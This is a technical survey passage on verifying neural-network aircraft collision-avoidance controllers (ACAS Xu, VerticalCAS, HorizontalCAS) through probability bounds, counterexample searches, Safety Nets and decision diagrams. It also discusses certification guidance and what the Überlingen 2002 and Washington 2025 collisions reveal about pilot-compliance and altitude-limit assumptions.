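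Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead calculate an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC. They begin with one cell that covers the whole state space and split any cell in which the network could give more than one advisory. This produces large cells where the advice is constant and small ones where it changes. If the network gives different advice at two corners of a cell, the program splits the cell without calling the verifier. This method took 11 minutes for the full model, compared with an estimated four and a half hours if every cell were the smallest size.

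The second stage is the model checking calculation described earlier, adapted to cells:

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(a)} P(c').$$

Here $A_c$ contains the advisories that the network could give in cell $c$. The aircraft make response $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $C_i(a)$ contains the cells that this response could lead to under advisory $a$. The first maximum accounts for the worst possible advisory, and the second accounts for the worst position within the cell. Every cell that overlaps an NMAC has probability 1.

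Both assumptions can greatly exaggerate the risk. In the hand-worked example, let one cell cover $h = 0$ and $h = 1$, and the next cover $h = 2$ and $h = 3$. With one step left, the policy climbs from both 0 and 1. If the noise is −1, the ownship ends at 0 or 1. If it is zero, the ownship ends at 1 or 2. Both ranges overlap the cell that contains the collision, so the calculation counts both as collisions and gives a bound of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. If each altitude has its own cell, the bounds equal the exact risks, 0.25 at $h = 0$ and zero at $h = 1$.

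The program therefore splits a cell whenever the cells it could lead to have very different probabilities. The next table shows the effect on a version of VerticalCAS in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The bound is for the most dangerous starting state with 40 seconds left.

| Cells split where | Number of cells | Time (s) | Bound on NMAC probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice changes | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
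| Also where next-cell probabilities differ by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| The same, over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| The same, over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| Also where the choice of advisory matters by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same network and modelled aircraft, so the improvement from 1.0 to 0.0268 comes entirely from a more precise calculation.

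For the full model, in which the intruder can start with any vertical rate, the bound is 0.0605. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The worst case occurs when both aircraft are descending fast and the ownship is catching up with the intruder from above. If both start level, the bound is 0.0473. Katz, Julian and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of many starting states and found a similar pattern with somewhat lower probabilities, which suggests the bound is fairly tight.

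Much of the 6% risk, which would be alarming in a real system, probably comes from the modelled pilot. The pilot responds one second late to any order to climb or descend, then accelerates in the right direction with probability 0.8 and in the wrong direction, at a third of g, with probability 0.2. The intruder accelerates up or down at an eighth of g, or not at all, with equal probability. Under the same assumptions, the original table had only slightly lower NMAC probabilities than the networks. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou calculated a highest probability of 0.00069 for the ACAS Xa prototype with pilots who respond late but never move against an advisory. The difference in pilots is an obvious reason for the gap, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

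The model has no sensor error, and the paper doesn't test other kinds of pilot. Longer delays would require more state variables to record older advisories. The bound applies to the worst starting state, not to average traffic, so it cannot replace a risk ratio.

Early in the work, the method revealed an error in the limits the researchers had used to generate the policy. They say they could easily have overlooked it.

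### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran start from the NMAC and look for encounters that could have led to it. They first add a step that rounds the positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them. Only a finite number of inputs remain, so the computer can run the network on each relevant one and does not have to analyse its ReLU units. The search then works as follows:

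1. Divide all the states that count as an NMAC into small groups. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 groups. Each has a definite previous advisory.
2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the ownship was following that advisory.
3. Keep only the states in which the network would have given that advisory, and go back another second.
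4. Stop when no states are left or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range.

If no states are left, no encounter leads to that group. If the search gets beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC with the rounded inputs. The researchers then replay the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, the researchers halve one of the rounding steps and try again.

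They had set out to prove the system safe. Instead, the search usually found an NMAC in the original networks in less than a minute. Besides the encounter at the start of this section, they describe three others:

- **A turn that is not enough.** The intruder approaches from the front left at 1,113 feet per second. The system orders a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship flies at only 140 feet per second and the aircraft come within 309 feet. They would have passed about 490 feet apart without any advice, so the system failed to resolve this NMAC but did not create it.
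- **A turn that lasts too long.** The ownship flies at 964 feet per second and turns right for 70 seconds. It appears that the aircraft would have missed each other if the system had stopped the turn a few seconds earlier.
- **A jump in the inputs.** An intruder flying at 390 feet per second passes directly behind a slower ownship. Its bearing changes from −180 to 180 degrees, which is almost the same direction but a completely different number. At that moment the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and an NMAC follows.

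The last fault is probably the easiest to fix, because designers can describe the intruder's position with coordinates that have no such jump. Julian and Kochenderfer had already done this for HorizontalCAS because it made the reachable regions easier to calculate.

All these encounters assume that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Relaxing these favourable assumptions cannot make the system safe, because the counterexamples remain possible and new ones may appear. If pilots may take up to five seconds to respond, some will still respond at once, and an intruder that is free to turn may still fly straight.

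Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system always avoids an NMAC when the ownship flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, a computation that took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, and between 950 and 1,000 the system is unsafe. The proof also assumes that the intruder never turns, and a faster intruder that pursued the ownship could still reach it. NMACs were checked for only once per second, so a brief one between checks could be missed. The proof covers the networks only with the rounding step, so a manufacturer who wanted to rely on it would have to install that step too.

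To find out how rare the failures are, they simulated 150 million random encounters at the same altitude. About one in 88,000 ended in an NMAC. Another 150 million encounters, in which the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, produced only about seven NMACs. These simulations gave every speed and angle the same probability, so they do not estimate the risk in real traffic. Random testing also missed failures at high speeds. In the first set, no NMAC involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882.

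The counterexamples are compatible with the earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues, which measured average safety. Those simulations included sensor errors and manoeuvring aircraft, so an NMAC could have had several causes, whereas in Bak and Tran's encounters the networks' advice is faulty or comes too late. The networks compress the table of an early ACAS Xu prototype, and regulators have not approved them for any aircraft, so the counterexamples do not show that the standardised ACAS Xu has the same faults.

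### Work on the same models in 2025 and 2026

According to Ladner and colleagues, the original ACAS Xu benchmark in VNN-COMP still checks the networks one output at a time. A separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for networks that control a moving system. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers a round in which five tools attempted 12 problems, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) continues the series.

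Certification researchers also still use the open models. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) uses both models to demonstrate a method for checking how well data cover the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. It calls them proof-of-concept implementations and sets the intruder's vertical rate in VerticalCAS to zero, following earlier work in which only the ownship manoeuvres. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) keeps this rate as an input to the networks. The choice matters for safety claims because Teuber and colleagues could prove two VerticalCAS networks safe only for an intruder in level flight.

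## Making a compressed controller agree exactly with its table

Verifying a network requires a statement of what it should do, and nobody has a complete one for collision avoidance. The ten ACAS Xu properties cover a tiny part of the input space, and the safe regions depend on assumptions about pilots and intruders. Another approach is to use the logic table itself as the specification. A compressed controller is then correct if it gives the same advice as the table in every state, which a computer can check without a definition of good advice.

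*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) argues for this approach on regulatory grounds. The tables are part of the ACAS Xu standard, while the ten properties have no explicit link to it.

A compressed controller can match the table in most states and still get many turns wrong, because the table outputs COC in most states. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched 92–99% of the COC entries but only 57–70% of the turn entries. Some of these errors probably occur because the networks imitate an early prototype whose table had 120 million points, while the tables in this comparison have 449 million. Julian and colleagues had reported matching at least 90% of the turns in the prototype's table.

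### A network with a list of its mistakes

A Safety Net combines a neural network with a small lookup table. Engineers train the network to imitate the full table. They then compare the two over the whole input space and, wherever they differ, copy the full table's advisory into the small table. In flight, a check module looks for the current state in the small table. If the state is there, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network.

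The combined system is correct even if the network is poor, because more mistakes only make the small table larger. Developers normally hold back some data to test a network on cases it has not seen. Here, the full table contains every case that matters, so they train and test the network on all of it and want it to overfit.

Damour and colleagues tested the idea on the turn logic of ACAS Xu. They divided the input space into boxes with the table's grid points at the corners, then used verifiers to find every advisory the network could give in each box. A box passed if each of these advisories also appeared at one of its corners. They stored the boxes that failed in the small table.

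The researchers fixed $\tau$ at zero and the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second to keep the number of boxes at 304,000. DeepPoly, a fast but approximate verifier, settled the easier boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower exact verifiers took another 48 to 63 hours on the rest. The two designs the researchers selected agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. Letting the speeds vary as well would require about 36.8 million boxes. The researchers argue that slower aircraft usually get the same advice, but their guarantee covers only the one pair of speeds.

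### The German Aerospace Center's version

Damour and colleagues did not publish enough detail for others to rebuild their system. In June 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center released open Safety Nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, described in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They compared 120 network designs, training each five times. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units. Networks trained to output only the best advisory made far fewer errors than networks trained to reproduce all the scores.

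The next table shows the final systems. Its last two rows and the numbers of exceptions follow from the grid sizes. A MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions in the small table | About 7,500 | About 813,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
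| Memory for the small table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Whole Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Full table with all scores | 41 MiB | 1,250 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

(The 2019 paper on HorizontalCAS gives 21.8 million states, but its table size of 40.6 MB fits the smaller number used here.)

The reported size reduction from the Safety Nets is almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS, both measured against the 4 GiB of a full ACAS X table. HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS have much smaller tables, and compared with those, the Safety Nets are only about nine times smaller for HorizontalCAS and six times smaller for VerticalCAS.

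Even this comparison is too favourable to the Safety Nets, because the full tables hold a score for every advisory, while the Safety Nets return only the best one. A plain list of the best advisories, with one byte per grid point, would use less memory than either Safety Net. The researchers estimate that a more compact format for the exceptions would reduce the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB. But the plain list could also be reduced, to 17 MiB, because distinguishing nine advisories takes only four bits per grid point.

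For these two models, the method guarantees agreement but does not save memory. It might save memory for a larger table if the network stayed small and made few mistakes. The researchers warn against using their figures to estimate the size of a certified system, which would have to handle the full range of speeds.

### Between the grid points

The German researchers compared the networks with the tables at every grid point. In flight, their system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point before using the small table or the network. It therefore gives the table's advice for every state it evaluates, but the aircraft is usually between those states. In HorizontalCAS, the bearings on the grid are 9 degrees apart, so neighbouring positions at a distance of 20,000 feet are about 3,100 feet apart.

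Rounding can give different advice from interpolation, which ACAS Xa uses. In the earlier example, the costs of climbing, descending and levelling off are 0, 10 and 4 at one grid point and 10, 0 and 4 at the next. Levelling off has the lowest interpolated cost in the middle fifth of the gap between them, but rounding gives a climb in the half nearer the first point and a descent in the other half. A Safety Net could therefore match the table at both points and still advise a climb or descent where interpolation would advise levelling off.

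This difference may not arise for turns. Boniol and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu logic as using the nearest grid point, although according to the German study, the original systems interpolate.

The boxes that Damour and colleagues used cover the space between grid points, but their test does not require exact agreement there. If the table gives COC at one corner of a box and "weak left" at another, the network may give either advisory anywhere inside. The test fixes the network's output completely only in the 87% of boxes where the table gave a single advisory. The test can also reject advice that interpolation would produce. In the example above, a network that gave "level off" would fail because that advisory appears at neither grid point.

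### Replacing the table with a decision diagram

Boniol and colleagues compress the table without a neural network. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, and paths that lead to the same remaining questions share them. The hand-worked example is small enough to show how this works. For altitudes from 0 to 3 and one to four steps left, its best policy has 16 entries, which four questions can replace:

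1. Is $h$ at least 2? If so, wait.
2. If not, is $h$ equal to 1? If so, alert.
3. If not, are there one or two steps left? If so, alert.
4. If not, are there three steps left? If so, alert. If there are four, wait.

ACAS Xu has five tables for turns, one for each previous advisory, and each table has 89.8 million states. Thirty bits identify a state: six each for the distance, bearing and heading, and four each for the two speeds and $\tau$. The researchers number the grid values with a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by one bit; in ordinary binary, 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) differ by four. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so a code that keeps their bits similar lets more paths share questions.

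The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size. For one table, a standard reordering program reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The program put the questions about $\tau$ near the end, which suggests that $\tau$ has relatively little influence on the advice. Boniol and colleagues conclude that dividing the original networks by $\tau$ may not have been the best choice.

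They first build a separate diagram for each advisory and confirm that every state belongs to exactly one of them. They then drop the largest diagram, since its advisory applies whenever the other four do not. The finished program takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB for each table, compared with 944 MB for the table itself. They checked the program against every entry in the table.

Most of the 944 MB holds scores, which the diagrams leave out. Boniol and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the table's size by ten for a fair comparison, which still leaves the diagrams 34 to 52 times smaller. A plain list with three bits per state would take 34 MB. Unlike the two German Safety Nets, the diagrams are much smaller than a plain list of the same decisions. On four small onboard computers, the diagrams take an average of 3 to 7 microseconds per decision, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks.

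### A property as an empty intersection

A decision diagram also makes properties easy to check. Let $P$ be the set of states where a property applies, and $B$ the set where the table's advice breaks the requirement. The property holds if

$$P \cap B = \varnothing.$$

The program can compute this intersection from the diagrams without listing the states. If it is not empty, every state in it is a counterexample.

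Suppose the system in the hand-worked example must alert whenever the aircraft are at the same altitude. Then $P$ contains the four states with $h = 0$, and $B$ contains every state where the policy waits. The only state in both sets is the one with $h = 0$ and four steps left. The property fails there, although waiting is the best action under the model.

The method can also handle properties that compare two inputs, which none of the ten original properties do. Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property, which requires COC when the intruder is at least 8,500 feet directly behind the ownship and no faster than it. This property holds for all five tables.

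### Advice without scores

The onboard system needs the scores as well as the best advisory, because it averages the scores over the possible states of both aircraft, adds online costs and combines the results for several intruders. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can handle only one intruder because they output only an advisory. The German Safety Nets have the same limitation for the same reason.

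In the earlier case, the ownship is probably two units above the intruder but may be only one. Averaging the costs leads to a climb. A system that stores only the best advisory for each state could at most take a vote weighted by probability, and would wrongly choose to wait even though every stored advisory is correct.

Adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger. Boniol and colleagues estimate that encoding the lowest cost would take about 15 more bits. They leave a more compact encoding to future work.

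### What regulators ask of a trained network

Conventional avionics standards expect engineers to trace each piece of software to a requirement, which they cannot do for the weights of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed guidance on "learning assurance", the evidence that a trained model does what its developers intended. The second issue of EASA's concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them.

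*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* matches the method to the objectives in that issue. Objective LM-04 calls for a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its training data. For large networks, the limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful. The researchers argue that the limit is zero with a Safety Net because they have checked every grid point. Objectives LM-10 and IMP-11 call for testing the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft against their requirements. If the table is the requirement, the same check serves as both tests.

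The argument is sound for a system that accepts only grid points. It does not establish whether rounding to those points is acceptable in flight, which regulators would have to judge separately.

The guidance is still changing, and in June 2026 EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also splits LM-04 into a pre-training objective and a post-training objective. Checking every grid point can satisfy the post-training objective for a Safety Net, but the German researchers concede that statistical limits are still too loose to satisfy the pre-training one.

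Binding rules will take longer. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments on EASA's first regulatory proposal had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard on how to develop such systems. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE International has worked on it since 2019. The standard was originally called AS6983 and is now ARP6983, or ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A supporting report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

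Some of the ACAS Xu researchers have already tried to apply the draft standard. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) wrote an assurance case (a structured argument linking each claim to its evidence) for the ACAS Xu Safety Net. They warn that parts of the assurance case may have to change to fit the final standard.

### What an exact copy inherits

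The German researchers describe their Safety Nets as "100% correct", meaning that the advice matches the table at every grid point. If the table's model or costs are wrong, an exact copy will give the same bad advice.

The tables do not satisfy all ten ACAS Xu properties. Boniol and colleagues found violations of properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 in some of the five tables and confirmed each counterexample in the original data. Property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, fails in the tables for a previous advisory of "weak left" or "weak right". A Safety Net for those tables would have to store the strong turn as the right answer, even if its network had avoided it.

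Some of these violations do not conflict with the earlier proofs about the networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues had proved property 5 only for a network used when the previous output was COC, and the table for that case also satisfies it. Their check of property 7 had timed out. Properties 1 and 2 concern the score of COC, and the diagrams do not contain that score, so Boniol and colleagues presumably tested a different version of these properties. The table satisfies property 8, which one network had violated, so a Safety Net would correct a real mistake by that network.

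Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the operational properties should be treated as correct. Neither is right in every case. In the hand-worked example, the policy is right and the rule about alerting at equal altitude is wrong. In the ACAS Xa prototype that Jeannin and colleagues examined, some counterexamples were real defects in the table's advice. A mismatch shows designers where to look, but they still have to work out what would happen in the encounter.

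Errors in the model are harder to notice because the copy and the table agree perfectly. For example, the hand-worked policy became nine times as risky when a drift, once begun, usually continued. An exact copy would be just as risky, and comparing it with the table would show no errors.

Exact agreement may also have little effect on average safety. A Safety Net removes only the differences between the network and the table, and those differences accounted for little of the risk in the earlier comparisons for ACAS Xu and VerticalCAS.

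The better reason to want an exact copy is that the evidence for the table also applies to it. Designers have spent years testing the ACAS X logic in simulations and flight trials, and committees have examined the results. Developers have to repeat much of that work for a compressed version unless it always gives the same advice as the table and the rest of the system uses that advice in the same way. Replacing interpolation with rounding, or dropping the scores, breaks that last condition.

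Damour and colleagues' assurance case includes the objection that matching standardised data may not be enough, and they also compare the Safety Net with the table in simulated encounters as an additional check. If such tests reveal a fault in the table, designers have to correct the model or the costs, compute a new table and rebuild the Safety Net. On the German researchers' workstation, training the networks took 77 hours for HorizontalCAS and 269 hours for VerticalCAS.

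## Two collisions and the assumptions they exposed: Überlingen 2002 and Washington 2025

An exact copy of a logic table inherits the table's assumptions about how crews behave and where aircraft meet. The collisions at Überlingen in 2002 and Washington in 2025 show what can happen when such assumptions fail. None of the four aircraft carried ACAS X, but three carried TCAS II. ACAS Xa keeps the advisories, coordination messages and low-altitude limits of TCAS II, so the same problems could affect it.

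### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter bound for Brussels were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone while a colleague rested, and was also directing another aircraft on a second radio frequency. The two aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people aboard the two planes died.

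The table is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, and on the report's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*.

| Seconds left | Controller | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 ft | | |
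| 36 | | TCAS: "descend" | Pilot starts to descend; TCAS: "climb" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and descends | |
| 33 | | | Copilot points out the climb advisory; instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 30 | | | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening |
| 29 | Repeats the order | | Instructor acknowledges it |
| 27 | | | Pilot pushes forward again |
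| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | |
| 8 | | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

The Tupolev crew had been discussing the Boeing's symbol on their TCAS display for more than a minute and a half before the first alert. After repeating the order to descend, the controller told them the traffic was at their two o'clock, to the right, when the Boeing was to their left.

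The collision happened because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. The next table gives rough vertical separations for other combinations. Where a crew obeys TCAS, the separations are calculated using the standard response, which is a five-second delay followed by a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute.

| Boeing crew | Tupolev crew | Vertical separation (ft) |
|---|---|---|
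| Obeys TCAS | Obeys TCAS | 1,470 |
| Obeys TCAS | Stays level | 740 |
| Stays level | Obeys the controller | 1,110 |
| Obeys TCAS | Obeys the controller | 0 |

Switzerland's comments in the appendices agree with the first row, citing a simulation in which the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The third row shows roughly what would have happened without TCAS if the controller had given the same order. This was therefore an induced collision, in the terms used for simulated encounters.

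### Why the crew followed the controller

The rules did not make clear what the Tupolev crew should do. ICAO's operating procedures let pilots use their best judgement in a conflict, while another ICAO text contained a warning not to manoeuvre against a resolution advisory (RA). Under European guidance, pilots were to follow the RA if a controller contradicted it. The Tupolev's flight manual, however, ranked looking out for other aircraft and following controllers' instructions above TCAS, which it described as an additional instrument.

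The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against their advisory. It also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Swiss air navigation company, which tolerated having a single controller working at night.

Many other pilots might have done the same. Learmount of the magazine *Flight International* spoke to pilots from British, Danish and Russian airlines, the Royal Air Force and two European pilots' unions. They said they would probably have followed the controller's two urgent instructions, even though they knew standard procedures required the opposite. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes a nearly identical conflict over Japan in January 2001, in which a trainee controller contradicted the advisory given to one of two airliners. The aircraft,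 carrying 677 people, narrowly missed each other.

ICAO has since changed its procedures so that pilots must follow an RA even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it. The BFU had argued for this in a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, writing that the design of TCAS leaves following the RA as the only possible procedure.

Version 7.1 also changed the reversal logic. The two aircraft left the same altitude within seconds of each other and descended together, the kind of encounter in which version 7.0 could fail to reverse its advice. Under the time limits in version 7.1, a reversal would have been possible from 26 to 4 seconds before the collision. The new advice would have been for the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to keep descending, but it would have failed if the Tupolev crew had decided at that moment to follow the original instruction to climb.

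### How often crews obey

Real crews are less reliable than the pilots modelled for the ACAS Xa prototypes, who may respond late but never deliberately move against an advisory. In the FAA figures quoted earlier, compliance was 65–70%. Morast (2026), in *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, cites a study, apparently by EUROCONTROL, in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly. The article, which argues for new cockpit equipment, does not define "weakly" or "incorrectly", so the two sets of figures are hard to compare. A crew that climbs too gently might count as compliant in the FAA figures but weak in the study Morast cites.

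Neither source distinguishes crews that do nothing after an advisory from crews that do the opposite, although doing the opposite is much more dangerous. In the hand-worked example, suppose one step remains and the ownship is one unit above the intruder. If the pilot obeys a climb advisory, a collision is impossible. If the pilot descends with probability $\varepsilon$, half of those descents end in a collision, so the risk is $0.5\varepsilon$, or 5% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. But climbing remains the best advice until $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.48, because waiting carries a 25% risk. In this state, a better pilot model would reveal the danger without changing the advice, so procedures and training would have to reduce the risk.

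An average compliance rate can also be correct and still misleading. Suppose crews obey 80% of advisories when the controller is silent and 10% when the controller contradicts them. If one advisory in seven comes with a contradictory instruction, the average is 70%. A model that uses this average overestimates compliance by a factor of seven in encounters like Überlingen. It cannot distinguish these encounters from the others because its state does not include the controller's instructions.

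Mistakes of this kind also persist. The pilot model used to bound the NMAC probability for VerticalCAS treats each second's wrong response as independent of the last, which makes a long run of wrong responses almost impossible. The Tupolev's crew descended against their advisory for 36 seconds because their reason for descending remained throughout.

### A warning at 448 feet over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. A US Army Black Hawk helicopter was following a published helicopter route along the Potomac River, on a flight to evaluate its pilot's flying with night vision goggles. The aircraft collided half a mile from the airport, and all 67 people on board the two aircraft died.

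According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet almost two minutes before the collision. The instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked to stay clear of it visually, and the controller approved. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching in the dark.

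With 17 seconds left, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. A helicopter pilot was pressing the transmit switch at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight.

The jet carried TCAS II, which announced "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. At that point the jet was 448 feet above the ground and about one nautical mile from the helicopter, and they were closing at about 200 knots. TCAS gave no RA because it suppresses RAs below 900 feet during descent and below 1,100 feet during climb.

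PSA's manual requires pilots to follow an RA even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, but prohibits manoeuvring on a traffic alert alone. The jet's pilots could therefore only look for the helicopter, and the spoken alert did not indicate where to look. They did not mention the alert aloud, and the jet pitched up sharply only in the last two seconds. Investigators later asked five PSA pilots for the altitude below which TCAS suppresses RAs, and only one knew it.

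The helicopter had no TCAS, and the rules did not require it. It could broadcast its position through ADS-B Out but was not doing so. The jet's TCAS could still detect it using the replies from its transponder. The helicopter's crew had tablets that could show nearby traffic, and at least one was connected to a portable receiver. Pilots normally strapped these tablets to a thigh, and usually only the pilot who was not flying looked at them.

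The helicopter was also too high. The instructor had told the pilot to descend to 200 feet, but the last recorded height was 278. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), by the pilots' union ALPA, explains that the altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew thought they were below the route's limit.

The NTSB lists the limits of the alerting systems only as a contributing factor. The first causes it lists are the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to act on warnings, and the heavy reliance on pilots seeing each other. It also names the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear, the overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to warn pilots about altimeter errors.

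### Why advisories stop near the ground

An airliner that followed an order to descend at 400 feet could hit the ground. Suppressing resolution advisories (RAs) at low altitude is therefore a safety requirement.

This argument does not apply to climbs, and the jet was above the helicopter, so a climb would have been the natural advisory. The main reason to suppress climbs is to avoid unnecessary alerts. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation by the NTSB's aircraft systems investigator, describes the limits as a tradeoff to minimise such alerts. Aircraft near an airport routinely pass close to each other while their pilots keep them apart visually. A climb advisory just before landing forces the crew to abandon the approach and fly back into busy airspace.

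The right limit depends on how often this would happen. Suppose that allowing RAs at lower altitudes would produce 10,000 unnecessary climbs for every collision it prevented. The change would improve safety only if fewer than one in 10,000 of those climbs caused an equally serious accident. We can't determine this from the Washington collision alone, because it illustrates the benefit of a lower limit but not the accidents that unnecessary climbs could cause.

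A climb advisory could have made a large difference. Suppose TCAS had issued one 15 seconds before the collision, the threshold in its lowest altitude band. The jet was descending at about 450 feet per minute. If its pilot had reacted after five seconds and then climbed at the standard rate, the jet would have been about 260 feet higher than it was when it reached the helicopter. A jet set up for landing might take longer to start climbing, but 260 feet leaves some margin for that delay.

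### Simulating the accident with ACAS X

The NTSB simulated the encounter with newer systems, and Wagner gives three results:

- **ACAS Xa on the jet, with its present limits.** The traffic alert came eight seconds earlier than with TCAS II. ACAS Xa suppresses RAs below the same altitudes, so the crew would still have received no order to climb.
- **ACAS Xa with the limit lowered to 300 feet.** The risk of an NMAC fell by more than 90%.
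- **A development version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter.** The risk fell by more than 50%, with the jet's TCAS II unchanged.

The first two results suggest that the altitude limit mattered more in this encounter than the method used to compute the advice. The percentages apply to the circumstances of this accident, not to the risk reduction in ordinary traffic. They also leave out the extra alerts that a lower limit would cause on other approaches. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS X first, and to require them on existing aircraft only if they proved safe.

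### What better verification could have found

At Überlingen, the assumption that crews obey advisories was wrong. Verifying the policy could not have revealed this, because verification assumes a pilot model and does not test it. The proofs by Jeannin and colleagues, for example, guarantee safety only if the pilot follows the advisory. Only records of real flights, or interviews like Learmount's, could have shown how crews would behave.

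The failure to reverse, however, is the clearest example in these two accidents of a problem that better verification of the policy could have caught. It was a fault in the logic itself, and a search would have exposed it if the modelled pilots had been free to keep moving against their advisories. The first stress tests of ACAS Xa, by Lee and colleagues, did not allow this behaviour.

The states in the table have no variable for the controller's instruction, so a checker can examine every one of them without considering it. Adding it would require a link from the ground, which would weaken the independence that protects the system from errors there. The BFU proposed sending information in the other direction. It recommended that ICAO develop a way to transmit RAs to controllers automatically, as quoted in the forum thread *Sky-crashGuide report released* (2004). The Zurich controller would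 then have had a chance to see that his order contradicted the advisory. But such a link also takes time to work, and he repeated the order only seven seconds after the advisory.

The Washington collision happened below the altitude limit that the designers of TCAS had deliberately set. TCAS worked as they intended, and a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded. To find this gap, someone would have had to question the limit, using data on how close aircraft and helicopters came to each other below it. The NTSB found that such data existed and that the FAA had failed to act on them.

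### ACAS Xr and the legislation

ACAS Xr could help helicopters in particular, because it can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, as Katz and colleagues explain. A helicopter that is too low to descend can still turn. EUROCONTROL had expected the ACAS Xr standard by autumn 2025, but it was still unfinished in January 2026. The NTSB asked the standards body RTCA to complete it, and asked the FAA to require ACAS Xr on all rotorcraft in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports. The NTSB also recommended ACAS X for new airliners and for existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS.

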